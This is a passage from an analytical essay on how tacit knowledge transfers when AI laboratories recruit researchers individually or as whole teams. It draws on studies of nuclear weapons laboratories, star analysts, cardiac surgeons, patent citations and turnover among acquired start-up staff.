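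The US nuclear weapons programme is an example on a national scale. In 1952 the United States founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything that the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Livermore's first two tests failed, and one explosion did not knock over the tower holding the device, according to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The new group was also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only cause. Dennis reports that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer takes about ten years, and that the United States had only 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War.

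In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if design work stopped and nobody trained successors. Later designers would have the documents but would need to rediscover some of the skill. A laboratory that loses most of the people who wrote its training stack faces a milder version of this problem.

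Still, several countries built nuclear weapons without the original designers. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will make early failures more likely and add time and cost. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but took four years to build its own bomb, slightly longer than the American project. It had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, and neither documents nor experienced designers could have replaced that industry. An AI developer trying to catch up without a large cluster is in a similar position, however good its recruits are.

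### Analysts and surgeons in new workplaces

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996 and studied their 1,052 star stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. When a bank hired a star, the star's performance fell sharply, the group around them worked less well, and the bank's market value fell. The stars also didn't stay long.

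A related study, *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the decline began immediately, lasted at least five years on average, and depended heavily on the kind of move.

| Kind of move | Effect on the star's performance |
|---|---|
| Without colleagues | among the largest declines |
| To a less capable bank | among the largest declines |
| Between equally capable banks | a decline lasting two years |
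| To a more capable bank | no significant decline |
| With other members of the team | no significant decline |

A researcher who leaves OpenAI without colleagues to join a less advanced developer is like an analyst who moves alone to a weaker bank. Moving alone and joining a weaker employer are the two least promising conditions. Meta's recruits were in a better position because Meta had plenty of chips and several of them had already worked together on GPT-4o, o3 or Gemini.

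The analysts did not move at random, however. A star might get an offer after an unusually good year, and an ordinary year afterwards would then look like a decline. That would not explain why analysts who moved with colleagues kept up their performance, unless banks made team offers mainly to the most consistent stars. The same caution applies to Anthropic, whose founders moved together from OpenAI but may also have been an exceptional group.

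Cardiac surgeons allow a fairer comparison, because many operate at more than one hospital during the same period. A surgeon's patients are more likely to survive at a hospital where the surgeon has recently performed many operations, while recent practice at other hospitals makes no significant difference. Surgeons take their training and manual skill from one hospital to another, but part of their performance seems to depend on familiarity with a hospital's staff, equipment and routines.

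An AI researcher's new workplace may have different chips, software and ways of approving experiments. The surgeons' results suggest that the researcher will need practice there, even after many successful runs elsewhere. A surgeon can perform many operations in a few months, but a laboratory may start only two large pretraining runs in a year. Researchers can practice more often on small experiments, which is another reason to give new recruits plenty of compute.

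### How much colleagues learn from a recruit

If a recruit's knowledge spreads to new colleagues, the company can keep it after the recruit leaves. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, used patents to measure this spread. They selected 3,976 patents filed from 1981 to 1990, each by a single inventor who later changed firms, and paired each one with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor had not moved. They then counted how often the recruit's new employer cited each patent before and after the move.

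The comparison patents are necessary because a company may hire someone whose field it already plans to enter. Suppose a company cites a recruit's patents twice a year before the move and five times a year afterwards, while its citations of comparable patents rise from one to two a year. One of the three added citations probably reflects the company's growing interest in the field, and the move accounts for the other two.

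After hiring an inventor, the new employer's citations to that inventor's earlier patents rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 per patent per year. Singh and Agrawal estimate the effect of hiring at 202 percent, and the published version of the paper, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), puts it at 219 percent. The absolute increase is small. For an inventor with ten earlier patents, citations rose from about one every seven years to one every two and a half.

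Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions. Singh and Agrawal found that only a third came from inventors at the company other than the recruits and their collaborators. The recruits' share stayed high over time, when it might have shrunk as colleagues learned. A company that loses a recruit after a year or two may therefore lose much of the benefit.

That share is probably smaller in an AI lab. Singh and Agrawal studied only patents with a single inventor, so the ideas they tracked had each depended on one person from the start. Dozens of people work on a large model, and they share code. When a recruit improves the training software, everyone who later starts a training run benefits, including people who don't understand the change. Patent citations also measure learning imperfectly, because examiners add some of them and inventors use many ideas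 without citing them.

### Why acquired staff leave sooner

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used American census data to compare workers who joined a company through an acquisition with regular hires who joined the same company in the same year. The sample covers 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires. Kim matched the two groups on age, gender and earnings. He left out founders and the earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale, but including them did not change the results.

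In the year after the acquisition, 34 percent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of the regular hires. The gap narrowed over the next two years. The top quarter of earners among the acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. Kim suggests that they may have been waiting for a large part of their shares to vest.

When people leave a team, it loses working relationships faster than it loses headcount. A team of 30 people contains 435 pairs of colleagues. If a third of the team leaves, the remaining 20 people form only 190 of those pairs, or 44 percent. If 12 percent leave, about 77 percent of the pairs remain. A buyer that pays extra for a team because its members know how to work together can lose more than half of those relationships in a year while keeping two thirds of the staff.

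Kim argues that acquired employees leave at higher rates because they did not choose their new employer. He measured how attached each company's workforce was to start-ups by checking where people had gone when they left. When the start-up scored higher than its buyer, the extra turnover among acquired workers was about 50 percent larger in the first year. The same mismatch made almost no difference for regular hires, who had known what they were joining.

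The data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, so some buyers may have dismissed people they didn't want. Kim reduced this problem by including only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters. Acquired workers who left after that were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed than regular hires who left, which suggests that many chose to leave for other jobs.

A buyer can reduce the losses. In the published version of his paper, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found smaller differences in turnover when the founders stayed together, when the acquired workers had been at the start-up longer, and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. In the earlier draft, he also found that companies lost fewer people as they gained experience with acquisitions.

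License-and-hire deals should retain staff better than ordinary acquisitions, which transfer people without asking them, because each employee can refuse the buyer's offer. That choice may be limited, as at Inflection, where anyone who refused would have stayed at a company that nearly everyone else was leaving. Amazon has also lost people from the Adept team, which suggests that individual offers don't guarantee retention.

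### How well the comparisons fit AI laboratories

AI work moves faster than the work in these earlier cases. The analysts' performance suffered for at least five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. A weapons designer needs about ten years of training, while someone on a good model team can work on a full generation of models in one year. Frequent experiments should help people adapt faster, but they also make old knowledge go out of date. A recruit who knows how a laboratory trained its last model may have little to offer on the next one, apart from judgment in choosing between new methods.

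Secret methods can also spread without anyone moving, as when DeepSeek found its own way to train a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Similarly, Collins found that a British and a French laboratory built an advanced version of the TEA laser no more than six months after the Canadians. So a follower shouldn't pay much for a single secret, which it may be able to work out before a recruit who knows it finishes their notice period.

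Tacit knowledge can also be built into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now it can buy a machine. AI developers similarly build know-how into software, so a follower can use an open-source program such as SGLang without hiring the people who wrote it. AI agents may speed this up, since they already provide some of the help with broken experiments that once required an experienced colleague.

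But software doesn't remove the need for experience. Even with public tools, Hugging Face had to restart a long training run, and Meta's recruits needed nine months to rebuild the pretraining stack. Inflection is the closest AI parallel to Livermore. It had to borrow back engineers who understood its code, although it was trying to run a business with a new staff rather than design a better model.

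These AI cases have no comparison groups, and companies rarely publish what a recruit taught them. A better test would follow researchers who changed laboratories and compare those who moved alone with those who moved with colleagues. It would need a measure of their work that doesn't depend on the laboratory's compute. Such a measure would be hard to find, because a model's score reflects hundreds of people and thousands of chips, and published papers include only what the employer was willing to release.

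### One by one or all together

Based on the studies, a team hired one by one should start slowly but have fairly good retention. Recruits will have to learn the new company's tools and whom to ask for help. Their performance should suffer least if they join a well-equipped laboratory. A team that moves together should start faster, but more of its members will leave early if they had little say in the move.

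A rough calculation shows how these effects might balance. It assumes that people hired individually start at half their full productivity and reach it steadily over a year, while members of an intact team are fully productive from the first day. It uses Kim's first-year departure rates and ignores later departures and replacements. In the first year, the intact team produces 83 percent as much as a fully productive team that loses nobody, and the individual hires produce 70 percent. By the end of that year, however, the intact team has kept only 66 percent of its members, against 88 percent for the individual hires. The individual hires' total output overtakes the intact team's about 19 months after hiring.

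The starting productivity is invented. The crossover would come later if the gap in departures narrowed, as it did in Kim's data, and sooner if the intact team also had to learn a new training stack. Even so, the calculation shows why a buyer that urgently needs one good model may prefer an intact team, while a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier should care more about who will stay to build the second.

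Kim's results suggest that keeping a new team separate helps retain its members, but separation also gives them fewer chances to teach the rest of the company. Singh and Agrawal found that recruits' ideas spread slowly even without such a barrier. Amazon's agents laboratory, built around the Adept team, was partly separate, and Amazon closed it after two years. A follower that wants a new team to change how it trains its main model probably has to put them in the same group as its existing engineers and accept the friction.

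Followers can also recruit small groups of former colleagues and let each person decide whether to join. That should preserve some working relationships without moving anyone against their will. Meta did this to some extent in 2025. Anthropic's founders went further by choosing one another as well as their new employer, but they had to start a company to do it.
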